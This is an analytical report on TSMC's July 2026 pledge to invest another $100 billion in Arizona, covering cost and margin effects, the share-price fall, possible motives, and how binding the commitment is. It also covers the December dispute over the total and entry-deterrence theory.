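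In July, Huang told CNBC that fab construction costs roughly four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, TrendForce reports. He had given the same ratio on an earnings call in January 2023, where TSMC said it applied to the building and not to the machines inside.

Randy Abrams of Credit Suisse had raised the subject by comparing two of TSMC's announced budgets. He estimated that TSMC was spending $60 billion in Tainan on capacity for about 200,000 wafers a month, or $300 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. The Arizona plan at the time came to $800 million per thousand. According to *Q4 FY2022 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), Huang would not put a number on the overall gap but said the main cause was the cost of constructing the building and its facilities. He attributed the high construction cost to labor, permits, safety and health rules, recent inflation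 and the cost of learning to build in a new place.

Later on the call, Rolf Bulk of New Street Research assumed the ratio covered the whole cost of building out a fab. Su corrected him, saying Huang had meant construction costs, "not the CapEx cost" (Insider Monkey, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*). Huang then declined to say how TSMC's capex is split between tools and construction.

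Machines usually account for most of the cost of a leading-edge fab, and their makers charge roughly the same in Taiwan and the United States. Suppose a Taiwanese fab costs $10 billion, with $2 billion for the building and $8 billion for equipment. If the building cost four and a half times as much in Arizona, it would cost $9 billion and the complete fab $17 billion, or 1.7 times as much as in Taiwan. A 35% tax credit on the full cost would reduce this to about $11 billion, a tenth more than in Taiwan. The American fab would cost 2.6 times as much after the credit only if both the building and the machines cost four times as much there. However, the plants TSMC added in July may not qualify for the credit, and Taiwan has its own tax breaks.

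Abrams's comparison implies a larger gap, of about 2.7 times. Construction alone could explain that only if the building made up nearly half the cost of a Taiwanese fab, which seems too much. His two budgets were probably not comparable, since TSMC had started the Tainan site years earlier and was building in Arizona from scratch. A reasonable guess is that a complete Arizona fab costs about twice as much as a Taiwanese one before subsidies.

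Building in America is also slower. *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), estimates that permits take about twice as long as in Taiwan, where the law limits how long officials can spend on some of them. Huang told Reuters in July that there were "physical constraints" in Arizona, including the number of construction workers available (Lee and Blanchard).

### How the extra cost reaches the gross margin

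TSMC spreads the cost of a new fab over the years it expects to use it, charging part of it against profit each year. This expense is called depreciation, and TSMC writes off machines much faster than buildings. If it depreciates the $8 billion of equipment over five years and the building over twenty, annual depreciation is $1.7 billion for the Taiwanese fab in the example and $2.05 billion for the American one. The American building costs four and a half times as much, but the fab's annual depreciation is only about a fifth higher.

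Wccftech puts depreciation per wafer four times higher in the United States. But its example compares a Taiwanese plant with an American one that makes a quarter as many wafers, so most of the difference in that example comes from low output. That part of the gap should shrink as TSMC makes more wafers in Arizona. The extra cost of higher wages and imported materials will probably last longer.

Margin dilution is how many percentage points costlier plants take off a company's overall gross margin. It depends on those plants' share of revenue and how far their margin falls below that of the company's other plants. If Arizona accounted for 10% of revenue at a gross margin 25 points below that of TSMC's other plants, it would lower the company's overall gross margin by 2.5 points.

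TSMC forecasts that its overseas fabs will dilute its margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years of the expansion and by 3 to 4 points later, as they grow to make up more of the company. Even so, TSMC seems to assume that these fabs will become more competitive. If Arizona's share of revenue in the example doubled to 20% and its margin stayed 25 points lower, dilution would reach 5 points, more than TSMC forecasts.

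The 2-nanometer node is also lowering TSMC's margin, because a new node produces relatively few working chips at first, while TSMC is already paying for the machines. This happens wherever the fab is, and it fades as output and yields rise. The table shows what each kind of margin dilution costs at revenue of $45.2 billion, the midpoint of TSMC's guidance for the third quarter of 2026.

| Source of dilution | Forecast | Gross profit forgone per quarter |
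|---|---|---|
| Overseas fabs, early years | 2–3 points | $0.9–1.4 billion |
| Overseas fabs, later years | 3–4 points | $1.4–1.8 billion |
| 2-nanometer ramp, second half of 2026 | 3–4 points | $1.4–1.8 billion |

A margin three percentage points lower would reduce TSMC's profit by about $1.4 billion a quarter, or $5.4 billion a year, compared with the same sales at Taiwanese costs. If TSMC could not have made those wafers in Taiwan, the Arizona fabs still add to its profit, even though they lower its margin.

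Customers also pay some of the extra cost, through the premium of up to 20% that AMD's Lisa Su described. At its second-quarter margin, TSMC spends about $32 to make a wafer that sells for $100 in Taiwan, and earns $68. Suppose the same wafer costs 50% more to make in Arizona, or $48. TSMC would earn $62 by selling it for $110 and $72 by selling it for $120. At the higher price, it would earn more per wafer than in Taiwan, even though its margin would be only 60%. An investor who looks only at the margin could therefore overestimate the harm to profit.

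The July pledge did not change TSMC's forecast for its overseas fabs. TSMC had given the same two ranges on its October 2025 earnings call, in remarks published by Stock Alarm. On that call, it also lowered its estimate for 2025 from 2–3 points to 1–2 because the company's overall scale had grown. The new plants may open too late to affect a forecast for "the next several years".

TSMC's first American venture is a less encouraging precedent. In 1996 its founder, Morris Chang, and three customers set up WaferTech, a plant in Washington State. Patel and colleagues report that the plant took four years to run normally, and that profit margins on identical products stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan. Chang later called American efforts to bring chipmaking home "a very expensive exercise in futility".

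Arizona has started better. In October 2024 its yields were about four percentage points above those of comparable Taiwanese fabs, though Patel and colleagues note that the process was already mature and most of the chips were small.

### The fall in TSMC's shares

The July call began after Taipei's stock exchange had closed, so investors there could first react on Friday 17 July. TSMC's shares fell 7.3% that day, or NT$180, to NT$2,290. This was their largest ever drop in Taiwan dollars, although they were still up nearly 50% for the year. TechNews' *台積電重挫 180 元創史上最大跌點，市值跌破 60 兆元* (2026) attributed the drop to TSMC's forecast of a lower gross margin in the third quarter.

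That forecast was for 66%, down from 67.7%, and TSMC blamed the 2-nanometer ramp for most of the decline. In April, TSMC (2026) had forecast that the ramp would lower the full-year figure by 2 to 3 points, starting in the second half. In July it forecast a reduction of 3 to 4 points in the second half, or about 2 points over the full year, which is no worse than the April forecast. But investors had apparently hoped that other improvements would offset more of the ramp's effect.

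The Arizona pledge may have contributed to the fall in TSMC's shares, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. *TSMC's US$100 billion bet* (Chen, 2026), a DIGITIMES article published that Friday, lists the pledge among the things investors focused on, along with the margin forecast and TSMC's changing global manufacturing strategy. The fall reduced TSMC's market value by about $145 billion at the exchange rate of the time, more than the entire pledge. Even an investor who expected the whole investment to be wasted would need another reason to mark the shares down that far.

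Other chip shares were falling too. ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) describes an on-and-off slump of about a month. Analysts blamed profit-taking and doubts about the scale of AI spending, and traders saw about even odds of an interest-rate rise in September. TSMC's American shares were down more than 3% on Friday afternoon and Nvidia's were down 1.4%, while the memory maker Micron's rose 3.5%. Constantin (2026), in *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue. Its stock fell 4%*, also read the fall as a sign that investors no longer accepted the benefits of AI spending without evidence.

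The day's share prices give little sign that investors saw the pledge as an attack on rivals. Intel, the rival with the most to lose in Arizona, fell only 0.8%, less than Nvidia or AMD. Applied Materials, which sells equipment to chipmakers and should profit from new fabs, fell 4.6%. One day's trading is weak evidence, but worries about AI spending would explain these moves better.

TSMC's shares dropped again after its October results, according to Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*. TSMC did not add to its Arizona pledge that day, so its shares can fall after strong results without a new pledge.

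### The analyst who named competition

Few analysts have publicly linked the July pledge to rivals. The clearest exception is Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen, who wrote in a research note that the commitment "could be in response to competitive risks" (quoted in LaPedus, *TSMC Posts Results, Invests $100B More In Arizona*). He pointed to new leading-edge investments by Samsung and by TeraFab, which has Intel as its technology partner.

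Sankar based this on what rivals were building. In the passage LaPedus quotes, Sankar does not mention Wei's remark that competition is "number one" or Huang's remark about leaving no food on the table. Charlie Chan and Gokul Hariharan asked about rivals on the July call, but neither linked them to Arizona. Sunny Lin's remark about securing TSMC's American business did concern Arizona, but tariffs could explain it as well as competition could.

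If Sankar is right, TSMC's pace in Arizona should depend partly on how its rivals do. Even with demand unchanged, it would build faster if Samsung or Intel signed more large customers, and might slow down if they failed. It would also prioritize wafer fabs over packaging plants, because Wei has welcomed Intel's help with packaging. So far TSMC has only sped up. In October it brought forward volume production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027, and Wei repeated that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others, according to 华尔街见闻. But a severe shortage would also lead a company to speed up, so the earlier date doesn't show whether TSMC was responding to competition or to demand.

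The timing counts against part of Sankar's explanation. In January 2026, journalists already expected TSMC to commit to at least four more Arizona plants, and Musk did not announce TeraFab until March. TeraFab could have affected when TSMC announced the plants or how many it promised, but it could not have prompted the original idea. Samsung is a more plausible influence, since it had its Texas plant and its Tesla contract by the summer of 2025.

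### Demand, without a reason for Arizona

Sankar attributed TSMC's higher capex budget for 2026 to "strong structural demand" for AI and other chips. Competition could still explain some of what TSMC builds in America, even if demand explains how much it builds worldwide.

Other banks also expect demand to keep TSMC building. 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期* reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts TSMC's capital spending at $85 billion in 2027 and UBS at $90 billion, compared with an average of $75 billion among analysts surveyed by Bloomberg. TSMC is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from its usual four or five.

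If AI demand is the reason for the pledge, TSMC can be expected to expand in several places at once, as it is doing in Taiwan, Japan and the United States. It can also be expected to delay the new Arizona plants if AI spending falls, whatever Samsung and Intel do.

This explanation accounts for the size of the investment much better than its location, since building in Arizona is slower and more expensive than in Taiwan. The choice of Arizona needs another reason, such as scarce land in Taiwan or customers who want American wafers.

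### Keeping Washington friendly

American scholars told Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社) that investments of this size help Taiwan manage its relations with the Trump administration. They also pointed out that the great majority of advanced chips are still made in Taiwan. The White House called the pledge proof that Trump's economic agenda was working.

Patel and colleagues had made a stronger version of this argument in December 2025. In their view, the "customers" that TSMC always says drive its overseas expansion are really foreign governments that want to depend less on Taiwan. They quote Chang, who said TSMC built its Arizona fab "at the urging of the U.S. government".

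Trump seems to have known about the new investment in advance. On 1 July he told Fox Business that TSMC had "just announced they're going to double the size" of its Arizona operations, Focus Taiwan reports. TSMC had made no such announcement, and neither Wei nor Huang mentioned the remark two weeks later. The remark suggests that TSMC had discussed its plans with the administration, but it doesn't show which side had asked for them.

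TSMC has reasons besides tariffs to want the US government's goodwill. Trump has repeatedly accused Taiwan of stealing America's chip business. Lee and Blanchard also cite a Reuters report that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation into a chip that ended up in a Huawei processor. Huang referred questions about that case to the US government, and no public evidence connects it with the pledge.

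If TSMC is investing to win Washington's goodwill, it should announce more American plants when Washington makes new demands, even in a year of weak orders. It should also care more about the size of the investment it announces than about when each plant opens. The first prediction is untested because there has been no year of weak orders since the first $100 billion pledge in March 2025.

The scholars, however, described a benefit to Taiwan, which does not establish why TSMC acted. The company's managers answer to all its shareholders, and the Taiwanese government holds only a small stake. TSMC also benefits from good relations with Washington, but it could probably have improved them with a smaller investment.

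Even the benefit to Taiwan is doubtful in the long run. Homare Endo, an emeritus professor at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argues that Taiwan will matter less to American strategy as the United States relies less on Taiwanese chips. 三立新聞網's *台積電赴美投資6年增22倍！* reports that she sees a strategic link between Trump's policy of bringing chipmaking home and a Washington think tank's proposal that the United States stay out of any conflict over Taiwan. If she is right, each new Arizona plant improves relations with the United States now but weakens Taiwan's protection later. Taiwan's government could still accept that risk if it thought a dispute with Trump was the more urgent danger.

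### Concern about profitability

Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* that the market had focused on the size of the spending, but investors were more concerned that expansion abroad could squeeze profits. Some cared more about whether the investment would be profitable than about why TSMC had pledged it.

If this concern is justified, TSMC's margin should come under more pressure as Arizona produces more, even after the 2-nanometer ramp ends. The third quarter was too early to show this. The gross margin fell to 66.4%, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to larger shipments of 2-nanometer chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Those chips rose from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue.

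TSMC can also afford a good deal of margin dilution. In January 2023, when it already had two Arizona fabs under way, it told investors that a long-term gross margin of 53% or higher was achievable. If its third-quarter gross margin fell by a further 4 percentage points, it would still be above 62%. TSMC can pass some of the cost on to customers, because its prices depend partly on where it makes the chips.

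That pricing power depends on the shortage. The plants TSMC pledged in July may open around 2030. By then customers could have more suppliers, and TSMC could find it harder to charge extra for Arizona wafers. TSMC would still have to pay for the buildings and machines, and a half-empty fab spreads those costs over fewer wafers. The dilution could then exceed the 3 to 4 points that TSMC forecasts.

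## How binding the pledge is

TSMC could delay or shrink the investment it announced in July 2026 without breaking any contract that it or the US government has made public. It has bought land for more plants in Arizona and is building several that it promised earlier. But it had no firm schedule for the plants it announced in July at the time, and has not published one since.

### From a pledge to a finished plant

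A company can announce a pledge without spending much, and if it drops the pledge, it mainly loses trust among customers, investors and officials. Once the board approves a budget, managers can spend the money, though the board can still change its mind. A contract obliges the company to pay, or to give something up if it pulls out. By the time a plant is finished, the company has spent the money and cannot recover most of it.

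TSMC's board is unlikely to have approved capital spending for most of the July $100 billion, because the plants have no construction dates. The board approves such spending at its quarterly meetings. In August 2024, for example, it agreed to put up to $7.5 billion into the Arizona subsidiary, and in February 2025 it approved about $17.1 billion for new capacity, packaging and fab construction, without a breakdown by country.

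The CHIPS Act award for the first three Arizona fabs is a contract, and TSMC loses milestone payments if it stops building. The Commerce Department mentioned no such agreement for the new plants in its July release, and TSMC has not published how many of them will be wafer fabs, which a construction contract would have to specify.

Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported in January that TSMC had entered into a $197 million purchase of a site with room for at least five more fabs. The price is about 0.2% of the $100 billion pledge, and TSMC could sell the land or leave it empty. The purchase is better evidence of what TSMC intended six months before the pledge than of any obligation to build.

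Companies sometimes abandon pledges like this. In 2017 Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, promised at the White House to invest $10 billion in a display factory in Wisconsin. By 2021 it had cut the plan to about $672 million. TSMC has a much better record. It has enlarged its Arizona plan four times and has one fab in production.

### A plan without a schedule

On the July call, Wei told Mehdi Hosseini that TSMC had a plan for the $100 billion but no firm schedule. Hosseini then asked whether the company was being flexible while also speeding up its American investment. According to TSMC's transcript, Su replied that the company was trying to move as fast as it could, "but everything is based on our customer needs". Wei added that TSMC was also hurrying its new plants in Taiwan and Japan because the gap between demand and supply was so big.

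These answers would let TSMC postpone the Arizona plants for years if demand for AI chips fell, and still truthfully say it was following its plan.

TSMC is also unlikely to start on everything soon, because the investment is so large. The full $265 billion equals more than four years of TSMC's worldwide capital spending at the 2026 rate, and Arizona gets only part of that spending. TSMC does not publish Arizona's share. If it were 30%, the same as Arizona's planned share of the newest capacity, TSMC would spend about $19 billion a year there. At that rate, it would take more than five years to spend the $100 billion added in July and about fourteen to spend the full $265 billion, some of which TSMC has already spent.

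Higher budgets would shorten this period. At $90 billion a year, the UBS forecast for 2027, the same share would cover $265 billion in about ten years. Morningstar, an investment research firm, raised its forecasts for TSMC's capex from 2026 to 2030 by an average of 22% after the July results. But it linked the higher 2026 budget to cloud companies' spending plans for 2027, so its forecasts do not show how much of the Arizona pledge it expects TSMC to carry out by 2030. On any of these figures, TSMC would probably spend much of the extra $100 billion after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

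### Construction so far

TSMC had one Arizona fab in production by early December 2026 and several more plants at earlier stages.

| Plant | Progress | Production target |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | Making N4 chips in volume since late 2024 | Already in production |
| Second fab | Building complete; equipment going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | Under construction since spring 2025 | By 2030, and probably 2028 |
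| Fourth fab | Early construction since April 2026 | By 2030 |
| First packaging plant | Early construction since April 2026 | By 2029 |
| Fifth fab | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No date given at the ceremony |
| Sixth fab and second packaging plant | Part of the March 2025 plan | By about 2030 |
| The "four or more" plants from July | Pledged | None |

The third fab shows how long the early stages take. TSMC announced it in April 2024 and broke ground about a year later, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). Equipment should start arriving in September 2027. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that installation would begin that year. That date probably belonged to the second fab, which was due to receive its equipment in 2026, though the third fab's schedule may have slipped since the report.

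TSMC said at its technology symposium in April that it had started early work on the fourth fab and the first packaging plant. Brown (2026) reported in *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* that TSMC planned to open a packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, while Electronics360 had given 2028 as the date for both packaging plants.

Even when a plant has a target date, that date can shift by years. The target for the second fab slipped from 2026 to 2028. TSMC then moved it up in January 2026 because, as Focus Taiwan reported, American customers had urged it to hurry. Customers can therefore speed up a fab that is already under construction, but they would have more trouble speeding up one that TSMC has not begun.

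The plants pledged in July will probably come after most of those already planned. In April, Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reported that construction under the earlier $165 billion plan would extend beyond 2030. Electronics360 gave 2030 as the target for the third to sixth fabs. On either timeline, TSMC would have to build many plants at once to open the July ones before the early 2030s.

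That would take many construction workers, and Huang had already called their number a constraint in July. In July 2023, TSMC postponed production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025 because it lacked skilled workers to install the equipment, although production began in late 2024 after all. The third, fourth and fifth fabs and the packaging plant now need workers at the same time, so TSMC may have to wait for crews to finish there before starting on the plants it added in July.

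### The October earnings call

Three months after the pledge, TSMC's third-quarter results made the commitment no firmer, and the $100 billion still did not appear in a published budget. On 15 October the company raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to about 44% but kept its capex guidance at $60–64 billion, and it said it was too early to give a figure for later years, 华尔街见闻 reports.

Wei said TSMC had nearly 25 projects under construction around the world and planned five or six plants abroad over the next several years. The Arizona plan includes 11 facilities that are not yet in production. Even if all five or six plants were in Arizona, at least five facilities would be left for later, and TSMC is also building in Japan and Germany. Wei may not have been counting plants already under way, in which case more of the Arizona plan would fit in that period. But the plants TSMC added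 last are the most likely to come after it.

On the same call, Wei confirmed publicly for the first time that TSMC was considering American sites outside Arizona, including Texas, and had sent a team there. The next month, TSMC filed for its Texas plant. TSMC describes the $265 billion as its investment in Arizona, so the Texas plant would presumably be in addition to that. But it would draw on the same money and experienced staff as the plants pledged in July, and TSMC could put Texas first without formally withdrawing any of its Arizona pledge.

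### The ceremony of 4 December

TSMC's pledged total appeared to rise by another $100 billion on 4 December 2026, at the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab. Trump, Tim Cook (now Apple's executive chair) and the chief executives of AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm attended, according to *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026). Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion. Trump then put the total at $365 billion and announced a 900-acre South Campus, presumably on the land from the January purchase.

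Several outlets reported the $100 billion as new money. Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment as Trump visits massive*, put the potential total at $365 billion. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) gave the same total but noted that the latest formal statements from TSMC and NIST still listed $265 billion.

TSMC then corrected the figure. A spokesperson said Wei had already mentioned the $100 billion on the July call, and the company wrote that its "official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). When Reuters asked the White House about the difference, an official repeated the $365 billion figure. The White House used it again in a release the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking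 expansion in Arizona* (2026).

Reuters wrote that Wei had announced an additional investment in his speech, but IT之家's *台积电回应“对美投资追加1000亿美元* (2026) says he was recalling the July increase, from $165 billion to $265 billion, and that Trump counted it a second time. Wei may have added to the confusion by joking, as quoted by Faisal, that whenever you meet supporters, "you need to add $100 billion". TSMC's correction supports IT之家's version and is the best guide to what the company has promised.

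The disagreement confirms how loose the pledge is, since two parties to a contract would be unlikely to differ by $100 billion over its value. But the correction also suggests that TSMC takes its own figure seriously, because it contradicted Trump within hours when it could have pleased him by leaving his total alone. TSMC must also avoid misleading its investors, and it may not want Washington to hold it to the larger sum if tariff relief comes to depend on commitments.

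The two sides' job figures don't match either. Wei expected 78,000 jobs in all, with 40,000 in construction, 18,000 at TSMC and 20,000 indirect. The White House promised more than 100,000 direct jobs.

Neither Reuters nor Deutscher reported competition among the reasons given at the ceremony. Wei said he was committed to building a highly advanced "ecosystem" in the United States. The customers talked about what they already buy. Cook said Apple chips made in Arizona would pass 100 million by the end of the year, and AMD's Lisa Su said her company had shipped millions of processors from there.

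According to Deutscher, TSMC's release added that the Phoenix site will eventually make A14 chips as well as the 4-, 3- and 2-nanometer generations. TSMC has not said which fabs will make the A14 chips or when. It also gave no node, capacity or production date for the fifth fab, which is part of the March 2025 plan.

### Whether a pledge can deter rivals

Michael Spence's *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977) argues that an established company can sometimes keep rivals out by building more capacity than it would otherwise need. If a rival enters, the company can use its spare capacity to increase output and push the price below what the rival needs to make a profit. Potential rivals stay out because they foresee this.

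In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit examined when a newcomer should believe an established company's threat to keep prices low. Low prices hurt the established company too, so it may do better to cut its output and share the market once a rival has entered. Dixit showed that having capacity already in place gives the company good reason to keep producing after the rival arrives. Suppose the capacity for one unit of output costs *r* to build and *w* to run. A company that has yet to build pays *w* + *r* for another unit, while one that has already built pays only *w*, because it cannot get *r* back.

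For example, let *w* and *r* both be $30. The price starts at $120 and falls by $1 for every unit sold, and each company chooses its most profitable output, given what the other produces. The rival must also pay a fixed cost of $200 to enter.

| If the rival enters | Leader has built nothing in advance | Leader has built capacity for 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's cost of one more unit | $60 | $30, up to 40 units |
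| Leader's output | 20 | 40 |
| Rival's output | 20 | 10 |
| Price | $80 | $70 |
| Rival's profit after the fixed cost | $200 | –$100 |

The rival enters if the leader has built nothing and stays out if the leader has built capacity for 40 units. If the leader has only announced that capacity, each unit still costs it $60 when the rival enters, and its most profitable output is 20 units. The rival can work this out, so it enters despite the announcement.

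Applying this argument to TSMC is an inference, since neither economist was writing about the company and its managers have not publicly explained the Arizona plants this way. The argument implies that the second and third Arizona fabs should worry Samsung and Intel more than the plants pledged in July, because TSMC has already spent heavily on those two fabs. If TSMC gave up on an Arizona fab, it could move the machines to Taiwan but not the building, which costs several times what it would there. That cost makes a finished Arizona fab an unusually strong commitment, but it also gives TSMC good reason to hesitate before starting one.

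The argument also fits the 2026 market poorly. A rival has little reason to fear low prices while customers cannot get enough chips. Samsung has already spent most of what its first Texas fab requires, so TSMC is too late to deter that investment. Samsung can also draw on its profits from memory chips, and the US government is a large shareholder in Intel, so either company might expand even if the expected return were low.

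TSMC has a better chance of influencing its rivals' later decisions, such as whether Samsung equips a second Texas fab or how much 14A capacity Intel builds. Those plants could open at about the same time as the ones TSMC pledged in July, perhaps after the shortage has ended. Construction dates would make TSMC's threat to fill the market more believable, and contracts with builders even more so. If TSMC mainly wanted to discourage rivals in July, it is odd that Wei declined to give a date when two analysts asked for one.
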